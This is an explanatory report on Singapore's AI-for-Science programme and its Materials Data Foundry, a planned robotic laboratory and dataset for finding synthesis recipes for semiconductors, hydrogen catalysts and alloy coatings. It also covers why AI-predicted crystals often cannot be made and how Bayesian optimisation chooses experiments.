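# Singapore's use of AI to find recipes for semiconductor and clean-hydrogen materials

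## What did Singapore announce in June 2026?

On 16 June 2026, Singapore officials launched the first eight projects of AI-for-Science, a S$120 million national funding programme. One of them is the Materials Data Foundry, a robotic laboratory and open dataset that the National University of Singapore and the University of Toronto plan to build in Singapore, funded mainly by the programme. The dataset is meant to pair step-by-step records of how people make real solids with measurements of the solids' properties, which AI for materials research mostly lacks. Researchers at the two universities want to train AI models on this data to find recipes for new computer-chip materials, materials that help produce clean hydrogen, and protective metal coatings.

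A semiconductor conducts electricity less readily than a metal but more readily than an insulator, and engineers can control its conductivity, for instance with a voltage. Silicon is the most familiar example, and a modern processor contains billions of tiny silicon switches. An electrolyser uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen counts as clean when the electricity comes from low-carbon sources. The electrolyser's electrodes carry a catalyst, a material that speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed. The catalyst should be efficient enough to avoid wasting electricity and durable enough not to wear out quickly.

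To make a good semiconductor or catalyst, chemists need more than its chemical formula. They also need a synthesis route, or recipe, which specifies the ingredients, the order of the steps, and the temperatures, pressures and times. Two samples with the same formula can behave quite differently if they were made by different routes, partly because real crystals contain defects, or breaks in their ideal pattern, such as a missing atom. Some defects ruin a material, but others are added deliberately, such as the few phosphorus atoms that chipmakers put into silicon so that it conducts better.

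The Singapore plan applies two technologies to this old problem. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots. The Materials Data Foundry is meant to be a self-driving laboratory that produces training data for foundation models of materials.

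### The launch and the programme behind it

Tan Chorh Chuan, the senior civil servant in charge of national research and development, announced the start of the eight projects at the AI4X-Accelerate Conference, a scientific meeting in Singapore. The organisers' programme, AI4X – Accelerate (2026), lists 256 talks over four days, with fifteen minutes for Tan on the first day. The University of Toronto's *AI4X-Accelerate Conference 2026* names Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Konstantin Novoselov as the conference's co-chairs. They also direct the two institutes behind the Materials Data Foundry, one of the eight projects. Aspuru-Guzik directs the Acceleration Consortium in Toronto, and Novoselov, who won the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments on graphene, directs the Institute for Functional Intelligent Materials in Singapore. Their role as co-chairs may help to explain why the Foundry got the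 headlines.

The link with Toronto began before the programme. In a 2024 talk, which the National Research Foundation published as *Speech by PS NRD A1for Science Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative 2024* (2024), Tan mentioned a recent visit to congratulate the University of Toronto on a C$200 million grant for self-driving laboratories at the Acceleration Consortium. The foundation, a department of the Prime Minister's Office, funds and steers Singapore's research and runs AI-for-Science.

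The Ministry of Digital Development and Information had already announced the S$120 million on 1 October 2024, in *Further S$120M investment in “AI for Science”* (2024), so it was not new money in June 2026. The funding was part of the country's revised national AI strategy. The ministry wanted AI methods that would transfer from one science to another and "bilingual" researchers, proficient in both AI and a scientific field. It named advanced materials and biomedical science as areas of interest and let the research community propose others.

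The money comes through two kinds of grant. Challenge grants fund the larger projects, including all eight that Tan launched. NUS Medicine's notice to applicants, *NRF AI-for-Science (AI4S) Challenge Grant Call*, lists a maximum of S$10 million per grant over three to five years, with applications opening on 2 January 2025. That maximum includes 15% for indirect costs (the host institution's overheads), so a full grant leaves somewhat under S$9 million for the research.

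Catalytic grants are for smaller, exploratory work. The National Research Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-for-Science (AI4S) Catalytic Grant Call Information Sheet* offers up to S$2 million for two to three years, and the call ran from August to October 2025. Each team needs two leaders, one with expertise in a science and one in AI, and by default its research staff work side by side at CREATE, a campus in Singapore where the Foundation houses joint research centres with foreign universities. The rules exclude the setting-up of facilities, so a robotic laboratory could hardly have come in by this door. They also give an idea of how much the Foundation hopes for. Applicants should aim at a "transformative step-change" in discovery, and the first example on offer is cutting the time a discovery takes by a factor of 100 or more. (Applicants can also qualify by making it possible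 to explore much larger sets of hypotheses, or to find things that would otherwise be out of reach.)

The Foundation expects the two schemes together to support up to 20 teams from Singapore, Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada. If each team has one project, eight Challenge grants would cost at most S$80 million and twelve Catalytic grants at most S$24 million. The total of S$104 million is within the S$120 million. At least one project outside the eight Challenge projects already has an award. Tohoku University's *Assistant Professor Lin Gu Invited to AI4X Accelerate Conference 2026* (2026) describes an AI-for-Science project on foundation models for fusion plasmas, the superheated gases inside experimental fusion reactors. Its subject would suit a Catalytic grant, though the university does not name the grant type.

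### The eight projects

Five of the eight projects listed in the National Research Foundation's *NRF announces eight inaugural projects under the AI-for-Science (AI4S) Initiative* (2026) are unrelated to chips or hydrogen. They are a model that analyses DNA, RNA and gene activity together, tools that check whether software is correct, a system for designing mRNA vaccines, virtual replicas of South-east Asian farmland, and a model that screens routine blood counts for signs of disease. Apart from the Materials Data Foundry, two projects are closer in subject: a search for better catalysts, under Singapore's research agency A*STAR and Imperial College London, and a study of the boundaries between materials in energy devices, under Nanyang Technological University and Kyoto University.

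Those last two are not hydrogen projects, though they are easy to mistake for them. The Foundation's summary of the Nanyang and Kyoto work opens with batteries and "electrolysers that produce hydrogen", but only as examples of devices in which boundaries between materials matter. The team's stated goals are better flow batteries (a large rechargeable type), conductive layers for windows that change colour on demand, and sensors for explosive or flammable molecules. The A*STAR and Imperial team says it aims to turn carbon dioxide into fuels, and to turn glycerol, a by-product of biodiesel, into specialty chemicals.

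The two aims that made the headlines, hydrogen and semiconductors, therefore belong to one project out of eight, the Materials Data Foundry. Descriptions of its scope differ. The Foundation lists three fields of application: energy, covering both the production and storage of hydrogen; electronics, meaning next-generation semiconductors; and infrastructure, meaning corrosion-resistant alloys. A joint release from the National University of Singapore and the University of Toronto describes a narrower opening phase, covering low-power and quantum-ready electronics, catalysts for producing hydrogen, and corrosion-resistant coatings for magnesium alloys. The release does not list hydrogen storage for this phase, and it gives the coatings the same standing as the other two areas, though they made no headlines.

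### Who pays for the Materials Data Foundry, and who takes part

The grant from the National Research Foundation is "close to S$10 million", about a twelfth of the whole programme, and it comes on top of an undisclosed amount of seed funding from the two universities. Press reports called this a "$10 million lab", which is slightly misleading because the grant also has to cover much besides a laboratory. The universities promise a dataset from 50,000 experiments, foundation models trained on it, open software that lets outsiders query the data or connect their own laboratories, and published protocols for automated laboratories of this kind. They gave no finishing date in June, but the terms of a Challenge grant would put it between 2029 and 2031 if the grant period began at the launch.

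The two industrial partners are Nvidia, the American designer of the chips that most large AI models run on, and VeChain, a blockchain company. The universities say both will help combine computed and experimental data and develop "AI- and blockchain-enabled algorithms" for choosing reaction pathways. They don't explain in the release how a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, would help choose a pathway, and the answer is not obvious. A more natural use would be to keep a trustworthy record of who contributed which data. The universities gave no figure for either company's contribution.

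### A plan or a working laboratory?

News coverage in June could leave readers with quite different ideas of how far along the work was. The fullest newspaper account is Lee (2026), *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors*, published in The Straits Times a little over an hour after Tan's slot. The present tense in the headline suggests that the work is already under way, but in the article Lee writes more carefully of the "set-up" of a laboratory and what it "aims" to do.

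The universities wrote on 16 June that they and their partners "will build" an open autonomous laboratory in Singapore, and they described nearly all of its work in the future tense. Ten days later, the Acceleration Consortium's *U of T & NUS partner to build world’s largest open materials dataset* (2026) still described the project as one that "will establish" a new laboratory. tech360.tv's *Singapore Unveils AI Programme to Accelerate Material Discovery*, which follows Lee's article almost point by point, states that the laboratory "is now operational", but nothing in the announcements by the people building it supports this.

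Less than seven weeks before the launch, Novoselov's institute was still agreeing on whose machines it would use. On 30 April the National University of Singapore reported in *NUS and ATLANT 3D to co-develop AI-driven materials discovery foundry at CREATE* (2026) that the institute had signed a memorandum of understanding with ATLANT 3D, a Danish company whose machines deposit materials with atomic precision. Such a memorandum normally records an intention to work together and is not an order for equipment. The company's technology is to become a core part of the institute's robotic materials hub, which "will be located" at CREATE and will support the AI-for-Science programme's automated laboratories. The university does not mention the Materials Data Foundry by name, so the hub and the foundry may be one facility or two that overlap.

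The best evidence that the facility already existed is weak. The National Research Foundation's summary is in the present tense, saying that the project "establishes" a purpose-built facility that "combines" robotic laboratories, live measurement and AI. But the Foundation describes all eight projects this way, including models that nobody had yet trained, and funders tend to summarise grants in the present tense. A few lines later, the Foundation calls the dataset "what would be" the most comprehensive of its kind in the world, which suggests that the dataset did not yet exist.

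The newspaper's headline is fair in a weaker sense. Novoselov spoke in April of "our AI-driven workflows", so researchers at the institute were already using AI in their work on materials. But the launch documents contain no results from the Materials Data Foundry itself, such as a recipe for a semiconductor or a hydrogen catalyst. The evidence from June shows a funded project with named leaders and numerical targets, but no laboratory yet.

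Claims about what the recipes would be good for call for the same caution. The manufacturing item on the universities' list of deliverables is "pathways to pilot manufacturing with industry partners". That is more modest than making materials "reliably and at scale", as the universities also write, or generating recipes for "mass producing tomorrow's critical technologies", as Lee writes. Pilot manufacturing is a small production run that tests whether a process works outside the laboratory, and many processes do not. Brandon Sutherland, who directs research operations at the Acceleration Consortium, told Lee that AI can already predict far more materials than anyone knows how to make, and that the gap is "only growing and growing". Sutherland described the laboratory as an attempt to help close that gap with experimental data.

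## Why is it harder to make a new material than to predict one?

Brandon Sutherland told Lee that AI can predict far more materials than anyone can make, but "predict" has a narrow meaning here. A predicted material is usually a list of atomic positions with a computed energy low enough that the crystal should not break down into other materials. The list doesn't include the ingredients, temperatures or times needed to make it, and it describes a more ordered crystal than any furnace produces.

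### How a computer judges whether a material is stable

The energy comes from density functional theory, the standard quantum-mechanical method for calculating the energy of an arrangement of atoms. An exact calculation would have to track how every electron in the crystal affects every other, which is impractical for more than a handful of atoms. Density functional theory uses only the electron density, which is the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. In principle the density determines the energy, but nobody knows the exact formula that links them. Physicists instead choose among approximate formulas, called functionals, and the more accurate ones generally take more computing time.

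An energy on its own settles little, because the same atoms could arrange themselves differently or separate into several compounds. Researchers therefore compare each candidate with its competitors. Take two invented elements, A and B, and measure energies in electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements. Suppose A₃B has an energy of −0.90, AB₃ has −1.18, and a newly proposed compound AB has −1.00. Equal amounts of A₃B and AB₃ contain the same atoms as AB, and their average energy is −1.04. The proposed compound's energy above the hull is the difference:

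−1.00 − (−1.04) = 0.04 eV per atom

If the atoms in AB could rearrange freely, they would separate into the other two compounds and release 0.04 eV per atom. The word "hull" comes from a graph of energy against composition, where a string stretched under the lowest points traces the convex hull. Researchers call a compound on the hull stable. A database can also calculate the hull without the candidate. A stable compound then gets a negative number, which shows how far its energy is below that of the competing compounds.

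This number is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. The string depends on which compounds researchers have already considered, so a new discovery can lower it and leave a compound once counted as stable above it. The energies are also approximate. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, cites errors of about 0.1 eV per atom for energies relative to the pure elements. For reactions between compounds, which matter more for the hull, the average error with the most common functional was 0.07 eV per atom in one benchmark. Both errors are larger than the 0.04 in the example.

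### What the calculation leaves out

A standard calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero, but chemists make most inorganic solids at high temperatures. At temperature *T* and pressure *P*, the Gibbs free energy, *G = E + PV − TS*, determines which phase (distinct form of solid) is most stable. Density functional theory supplies *E*. The pressure term, *PV*, is tiny for most solids in ordinary air, at most about 0.01 eV per atom according to seminar slides by Szymanski (2025). The entropy term, *TS*, is larger. According to the same slides, atomic vibrations alone contribute more than 0.1 eV per atom at high temperature. Much of that cancels when comparing two solids, since both vibrate, but the remainder can still change which one is more stable if their energies are close.

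Entropy also favors disorder. Suppose the computed crystal has two similar metals, each on its own set of sites, and a rival version has equal numbers of them scattered at random over the same sites. Random mixing lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per shared site, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. This is zero at absolute zero and about 0.076 eV at 1,000 °C. If half the atoms in the crystal sit on such sites, mixing at 1,000 °C lowers the free energy by 0.038 eV per atom, nearly the whole energy gap in the example above. The chemist ends up with a solid that has the right formula but the wrong structure, often one that was already described decades ago.

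Ingredients may not turn into the predicted material even when it is the most stable arrangement of their atoms. Atoms in a solid move slowly, an energy barrier can stall the reaction, and a competing compound may form faster and use up the ingredients. The number of defects, such as missing atoms, also depends on how fast the sample cooled and which gas surrounded it, so it can't be calculated from the formula and ideal structure alone. In its launch release, the National University of Singapore criticizes current AI tools for not accounting for defects, entropy and whether a material can be made.

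### Useful materials above the hull

The hull is also an unreliable guide in the other direction, because a metastable material can persist even though a lower-energy arrangement of the same atoms exists. Diamond is metastable at ordinary pressure, where graphite has the lower energy, but it doesn't turn into graphite because the energy barrier between the two is enormous.

Hafnium oxide is an example from chipmaking. One of its phases is ferroelectric, meaning it keeps an electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse, which makes it attractive for computer memory. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) puts that phase about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable one. A search that accepted only compounds on the hull would discard it.

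Many searches with a looser energy limit would also miss materials that can be made, if the limit is set in the wrong place. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 silicon dioxide structures within 0.01 eV of the hull in the Materials Project, a large public database of computed crystals. Cristobalite, a common natural form of silica, was not among them.

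They also tested a simple cut-off, counting a compound as makeable if it lies no more than 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. This rule caught about 80% of the compounds that the database lists as made, but only 53% of all the compounds it passed were listed as made. Some of the rest may be makeable but untried. The energy above the hull is therefore useful for narrowing down candidates, but a poor basis for the final selection.

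### DeepMind's 381,000 crystals

The best-known use of that sieve is GNoME, a set of neural networks from Google DeepMind that Merchant, Batzner and colleagues presented in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (November 2023). The team generated more than a billion candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals. The networks estimated each candidate's energy, and the team checked the promising ones with density functional theory, then retrained the networks on the results. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures that the networks predicted to be stable passed the check, up from under 6% at the start.

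The search produced 2.2 million structures that were more stable than the previously known competing materials. After the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the new hull. Older entries brought the total to 421,000 stable crystals, up from 48,000. The new structures displaced at least 5,000 compounds in existing databases from the hull. Later releases included structures slightly above it, and the public list now has 554,054 entries.

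All of these figures, including the 80%, compare one calculation with another. The laboratory evidence is that the team, which had started from database snapshots of March 2021, later found 736 of its structures among those that experimenters had recorded. Google DeepMind (2023) said outside researchers had created these structures "in concurrent work". This is decent evidence that the method can find real compounds, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make the other structures and counted the failures.

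Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two experienced solid-state chemists, checked a small part of the predictions by hand, mainly the first 250 entries in an online archive of about 2,000. (Cheetham was also a visiting professor at the National University of Singapore.) In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), they asked whether the compounds were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. More than 18,000 entries in the full list contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in tiny amounts. Another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these entries made up about 11% of the 384,870 then on the list.

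Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection to the DeepMind list concerned disorder, the mixing of different ions on the same crystal sites. One entry puts terbium and samarium on separate sites, although their ions carry the same charge and differ in radius by about 4%. In a real furnace they would almost certainly mix, producing a variant of a known structure. The symmetry of the listed crystals suggests that this problem is common, because separating ions that would really mix lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry types on the list, about a third of all entries, lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the main database of experimental structures, only one lacks it, and that type accounts for about 1% of structures. Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random from the full list and traced every one to a known structure type.

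Ten is a small sample, and part of the disagreement is about definitions, because these two critics call a compound a "material" only when it does something useful. They also accepted that the overall compositions were credible and that the list must contain some new compounds. Of their criticisms, later laboratory work has supported the one about ordering.

A check on the energies gave a milder result. DeepMind had recomputed part of its list with a more elaborate functional, and Aduru analysed the 139,541 released results. About 13% of the entries were no longer labelled stable. The share was 4% for one group of four-element alloys and 31% for four-element oxides containing metals from the scandium-to-zinc row of the periodic table. Aduru calls this a disagreement between methods, since neither functional is exact. The Materials Data Foundry wants oxides of several metals for its hydrogen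 catalysts. If those contain nickel, iron or cobalt, the computed labels may be least reliable for the materials the project needs.

### What happened when chemists tried

Physicists at the University of Florida ran the most direct test so far of the public lists, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). They picked 34 three-element compounds that at least one large database listed as on or near the hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc under argon and identified the products by X-ray diffraction. They also heated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week to give the atoms time to settle.

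Only eight of the 34 compositions formed an ordered compound of the predicted kind, and two of those had a different structure from the one with the lowest calculated energy. Three of the eight were already in the literature, including one that the Materials Project had marked as theoretical. By the strictest count, the team made three new compounds, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si.

The failures follow the pattern that Cheetham and Seshadri described. Ten targets produced a disordered crystal related to the predicted one, although for three of them the X-ray data could not rule out the ordered version. Another target produced a different kind of mixed solid. Eleven separated into several phases, most of them already known. GdFeGe₃, for instance, split into three known phases even though two databases listed its energy as comfortably below that of competing phases. The last four gave X-ray patterns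 that did not match the prediction and that the team could not fully identify.

Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are listed as stable in one and unstable in another. For two platinum compounds, the databases' figures differ by about 0.1 eV per atom.

Three quick checks would have spared the team most of its failures. The first is a model that estimates, from the formula alone, how likely the elements are to mix. The second is whether the target lies clearly below the hull in one particular database. The third is whether atomic vibrations would make the crystal unstable. The team tested this with a machine-learned interatomic potential, a model trained on quantum calculations that predicts the forces between atoms much faster than those calculations do. Eleven targets passed all three checks, and eight of those formed. None of the other 23 did. But the team found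 this rule in the same 34 results, so the rule still needs testing on new targets. A target that failed to form by arc melting might still form by another method.

Results from older tests vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues recount that in 2015 Gautier and colleagues attempted 16 predicted compounds from a single chemical family and made 15, all of them new. A year later Narayan and colleagues tried 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. Gautier's team had chosen a family that chemists understand well, and its purest products were at least 0.13 eV per atom lower in energy than competing phases, about five times the typical margin of the eight that formed in Florida. The errors and the entropy matter less when the margin is that large.

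### Generators and filters

Since 2023, researchers have tackled this problem with generative models, which design new crystals directly instead of screening candidates, and with synthesizability predictors, which estimate whether a chemist could make a given crystal.

Microsoft's MatterGen, the best-known generator for crystals, starts from atoms in random positions and adjusts them step by step until a plausible crystal appears. A user can ask for a particular chemistry or property. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by calculation, MatterGen's crystals were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those of earlier generators. The team made one in the laboratory, and its measured property came within 20% of the target. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that the compound was a disordered form of TaCr₂O₆, which chemists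 had first made in 1971. The model had therefore proposed a compound that could be made and had roughly the requested property, but the compound was not new.

It is also uncertain how far generators go beyond swapping elements. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce AI-generated crystals with the older method of replacing elements in similar known crystals and letting the atoms relax. The generators added little for highly symmetrical crystals but did better with less symmetrical ones.

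Chemists still make stable materials that AI generators miss. At Princeton, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) grew crystals of GdNiSn₄ and LuNiSn₄ and found a new type of structure in them, which they report in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*. They then tested whether two generators, MatterGen and DiffCSP++, could produce the structure from the formula, giving DiffCSP++ some extra hints about symmetry. Neither did within the number of attempts the team allowed, even though the structure is a stack of two familiar building blocks and density functional theory puts GdNiSn₄ on the hull.

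Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026) explain in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* that synthesizability predictors learn from databases of compounds that chemists have made, and do not model the physics of how one solid turns into another. The predictors' weak point is their negative examples, because failed attempts are rarely published. A compound labeled "not made" in the training data is usually just one that nobody has reported making.

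Prein and colleagues used such a predictor to choose compounds to make in the lab. It combines one model that uses the formula with another that uses the structure. Measured against database labels, 76% of its picks were correct, compared with 53% for the simple cut-off. The team scored 4.4 million computed crystals, then applied strict thresholds and removed toxic compounds, platinum-group metals and everything except oxides, which left about 500. Further screening cut those to 80, and the team tried to make 24 of them. Other models, trained on published recipes, suggested ingredients and furnace temperatures.

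Eight of the 24 samples fused to their crucibles. Seven of the 16 that the team could examine contained the target, a success rate of 44%, or 29% of all the samples. This round of experiments took three days. But chemists had already reported six of the seven materials. The seventh appears to be an oxide of yttrium, manganese and iron, and it made up only 3.3% of its sample. An earlier trial, which used a model given only formulas, produced none of its nine targets.

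Most predictors face easier tests. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports two compounds that a model called SyntheFormer had scored highly and that other laboratories then made in 2025. This is encouraging, but two successes mean little without knowing how many other high-scoring compounds chemists tried and failed to make.

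Even a perfect predictor would give the chemist only a yes or a no, not a recipe. Guillaume Lambard, of Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, argues that the field should start from the recipe, with AI designing executable synthesis protocols and not just arrangements of atoms. MIT's *How generative AI can help scientists synthesize complex materials* describes a step in that direction, a model that suggests synthesis routes for zeolites, porous crystals that industry uses as catalysts. The team followed the model's suggestions and made one new zeolite.

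### Is the gap growing?

Sutherland gave no figures for the claim that the gap between prediction and production keeps widening, but in terms of numbers of materials it is almost certainly right. DeepMind's search alone multiplied the number of computed stable crystals by nearly nine. Prein and colleagues put the number of proposed inorganic crystals at more than ten times the number chemists have made. Adding another hundred thousand proposals takes computer time, while making each real compound takes someone a week in a laboratory.

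The review *From prediction to realization* supports the same claim by contrasting DeepMind's 2.2 million structures with the 736 matches, but this comparison exaggerates the gap. Only 381,000 of the 2.2 million remained on the final hull, and many of those are radioactive or differ from a known compound only in an atomic ordering that would be lost in the furnace. Better filters could remove the entries that should not be on the list, which would narrow the gap without any experiments.

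Many of the remaining predictions involve combinations of elements that few people have explored. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compares 5,000 of DeepMind's published structures with the formulas that experimenters have recorded since 1980. Only 3.6% use a combination of elements that appears in that record, although most of the 5,000 have familiar proportions, such as 1:1:1. The 5,000 were a curated selection, so the figure may overstate the novelty of the whole list. Still, a compound can go unmade for decades simply because nobody has tried combining its elements.

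There is no good evidence either way on whether the typical material predicted by AI has become harder to make. Success in laboratory tests has ranged from none of 15 targets to 15 of 16, but the tests differed in chemistry, methods and definitions of success. Researchers still dispute the result of the largest test, by the robotic A-Lab in California. To see a trend, researchers would have to choose targets at random from each generation of predictions, try several routes to each, and publish the failures as well as the successes.

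## How is the Materials Data Foundry meant to work?

The team behind the Materials Data Foundry wants robots to do the slow, repetitive work of trying several routes to one material and recording the failures as carefully as the successes. The fullest account of the plan, NUS's *National University of Singapore and University of Toronto launch* (2026), describes a self-driving laboratory that also takes readings while each material forms.

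### One sample, start to finish

The release contains no worked example, so consider molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor that chemists can grow as a sheet three atoms thick. (The universities want to make two-dimensional semiconductors, though they don't mention this one by name.)

The software first has to choose a route. A common one heats molybdenum oxide powder in sulphur vapour at 700 to 800 °C. Another delivers molybdenum and sulphur as gaseous compounds that break up on a hot surface. For either route, the software must also set the growth rate and the temperature and pressure at each stage. The robots then load the ingredients and run the programme.

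While the sheet grows, instruments record the intermediates, compounds that form along the way and then react further. The universities list four methods. Mass spectrometry identifies gases by the masses of their molecules and fragments. Gas chromatography separates a mixture of gases by sending it through a long, narrow tube, where some gases travel faster than others. Raman spectroscopy shines a laser on the sample and measures slight changes in the colour of the scattered light. These changes depend on how the atoms vibrate, and so on the bonds between them. The fourth method measures photoluminescence, the light that a material gives off after absorbing other light. Defects can dim this light or shift its colour.

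The two optical methods work particularly well for molybdenum disulfide. The distance between two of its Raman peaks shows roughly how many layers have grown, and a single layer glows much more brightly than a thick crystal. The gas readings might show that the sulphur ran out halfway, which would explain a sheet that is still partly oxide. Some readings will be hard to take during growth. Photoluminescence usually fades as a sample gets hotter, and a furnace at 800 °C also glows, so that measurement will probably have to wait until the sample has cooled.

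The finished sample goes to modules that test its electronic, optical or catalytic performance. Its database entry should then contain the steps, the intermediates and the outcome in a standard format. The team plans to combine these records with microscope images, phase diagrams and simulations.

The four methods suit some of the project's targets better than others. Metals give off very little light under a laser, and many have a weak Raman signal or none, so these readings would reveal little about an alloy coating beyond any oxide on its surface. The universities don't list X-ray diffraction, which the Florida physicists used to identify their compounds, although a laboratory for crystalline solids could hardly work without it.

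### Varying the route as well as the composition

Most self-driving laboratories follow one procedure and vary its settings. The standard algorithm needs a fixed workflow with a clear set of parameters (Torresi and Friederich, 2025, *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*). The Foundry's robots are supposed to try different routes to a material as well as different compositions, which is the most unusual choice in the design.

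Making the same material by more than one route helps separate the effect of its chemistry from the effect of how it was made. Suppose a laboratory makes all its oxides from powders and all its sulfides from gases. If the sulfides conduct better, a model trained on the results could not separate the effect of their chemistry from that of the route. If the laboratory makes the same sulfide both ways, a consistent difference between the two sets of samples must come from the route.

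The partners have already tried smaller versions of the idea. *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Aspuru-Guzik helped to develop. It made films of an organic semiconductor, varying the amount of dopant (an additive that changes how the film conducts) and the heating afterwards to maximise hole mobility, a measure of how easily positive charges move through the film. The robot changed the processing, but only within a single route for making the films.

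A newer laboratory in Toronto comes closer to the Singapore plan. The Acceleration Consortium describes its self-driving laboratory for inorganic chemistry as a closed loop that combines synthesis in solution, synthesis from solids and electrochemical synthesis. The Singapore team would add a systematic comparison of synthesis routes, with the intermediates recorded, in a dataset open to everyone.

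This greatly increases the number of possible experiments. Five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations for one compound made by one route, while the project's target is 50,000 experiments in all. A powder route and a gas route may also need different machines, and a setting that matters in one may not exist in the other. The robots can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so the results depend heavily on how the software chooses experiments.

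### How the software chooses the next experiment

The universities plan to use active learning, which means using a model to choose the next experiment based on its predicted result or how informative it is likely to be. Self-driving laboratories usually do this with Bayesian optimisation. The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends it for expensive, noisy experiments and divides it into two parts, a surrogate model and an acquisition function.

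The surrogate model is a cheap statistical stand-in for the experiment. For any recipe that nobody has tried, it gives a forecast, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how uncertain the forecast is. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. One common formula for the correlation between the results at two temperatures, *T* and *T′*, is

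exp(−(*T* − *T′*)² / 2ℓ²)

Here ℓ is a length scale that the software estimates from the data. If ℓ is 150 °C, the correlation is 0.99 for temperatures 20 °C apart and 0.41 for temperatures 200 °C apart. A sample grown at 700 °C therefore gives a good idea of what would happen at 720 °C, but only a vague one at 900 °C.

The acquisition function turns the forecasts into a decision. A popular one is expected improvement. If the best score so far is *b*, a new sample that scores *y* improves on it by *y* − *b* when *y* is higher, and by nothing when it isn't. Averaging over all the scores that the surrogate considers possible, with a bell curve for their probabilities, gives

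EI = (μ − *b*) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *b*) / σ

φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*, which equals the chance that the new sample beats the old record. A high forecast raises the expected improvement, and so does a large uncertainty.

Suppose that each sheet of molybdenum disulfide gets a quality score out of 100, and that the best so far, grown at 700 °C, scored 70. The software is considering three other temperatures (all the numbers are invented):

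| Temperature | Forecast μ | Uncertainty σ | *z* | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 °C | 72 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.17 |
| 780 °C | 68 | 10 | −0.20 | 3.07 |
| 900 °C | 50 | 15 | −1.33 | 0.64 |

For 780 °C, Φ(−0.20) is 0.421 and φ(−0.20) is 0.391, so the expected improvement is −2 × 0.421 + 10 × 0.391 = 3.07. This is the highest of the three, so the robots would run the experiment at 780 °C even though the forecast there is below the current record. A sample made at 780 °C will probably be worse than the record but could be much better, while at 720 °C a small gain is likely and a large one is almost impossible.

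If the new sample scores 76, the score to beat rises from 70 to 76. The expected improvement at 720 °C then drops from 2.17 to 0.02, even if the forecast there doesn't change, so the search moves to another temperature.

A rule that always picked the most uncertain experiment would have chosen 900 °C instead. The choice of rule matters for the Foundry because the team wants both good materials and a dataset that other people can use to train models. Expected improvement concentrates the experiments around promising recipes and leaves little data on mediocre and bad ones, so a model trained on the results would have trouble predicting when a recipe fails. Picking the most uncertain experiments covers the possible recipes more evenly but produces many poor samples. The universities promise active-learning loops but have not announced which rule will pick the experiments or how they would divide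 the robots' time between the two aims.

A failed experiment may leave no quality score to enter in the formula. In the trial by Prein and colleagues, for example, eight samples fused to their crucibles. If the software scores such a sample as zero, it may avoid good recipes nearby, but if it leaves the sample out, it may make the same mistake again. A common remedy is to add a second model that estimates the chance of getting a usable sample. The software then multiplies the expected improvement by that chance. If 40% of runs at 780 °C fail and hardly any at 720 °C do, the expected improvement at 780 °C falls from 3.07 to 0.6 × 3.07 = 1.84, and 720 °C becomes the better choice.

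The standard method also ignores any measurements made before the final test, which would waste most of the Foundry's data. Torresi and Friederich's extension divides the work into stages and uses the measurements between them, called proxy measurements, to decide what to do next. If a Raman reading showed the wrong compound after the first stage, the software could abandon the sample and free the furnace. The universities plan separate search algorithms for choosing whole sequences of steps.

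### What the partners' earlier robots have done

Real materials have to meet several goals at once, and a group led by Kedar Hippalgaonkar, a principal investigator at Novoselov's institute, has tested software for this. *Evolution-guided Bayesian optimization for constrained multi-objective optimization in self-driving labs* (Low, Mekki-Berrada and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory that grows silver nanoparticles in solution from tiny seed crystals. The researchers wanted particular optical properties, a fast reaction and as few seeds as possible. These goals conflict, so there is no single best recipe, only a set of recipes that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another.

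The standard algorithm for such problems adapts expected improvement to several goals, scoring each experiment by how much it should extend the range of known trade-offs. Low and colleagues ran it alongside an evolutionary algorithm, which combines and alters the best existing recipes to produce new ones. Together they covered more of the possible trade-offs than the standard algorithm alone and proposed fewer recipes that broke the experiment's constraints. The team initially put the advantage at a modest 14%, after 15 runs and 72 data points.

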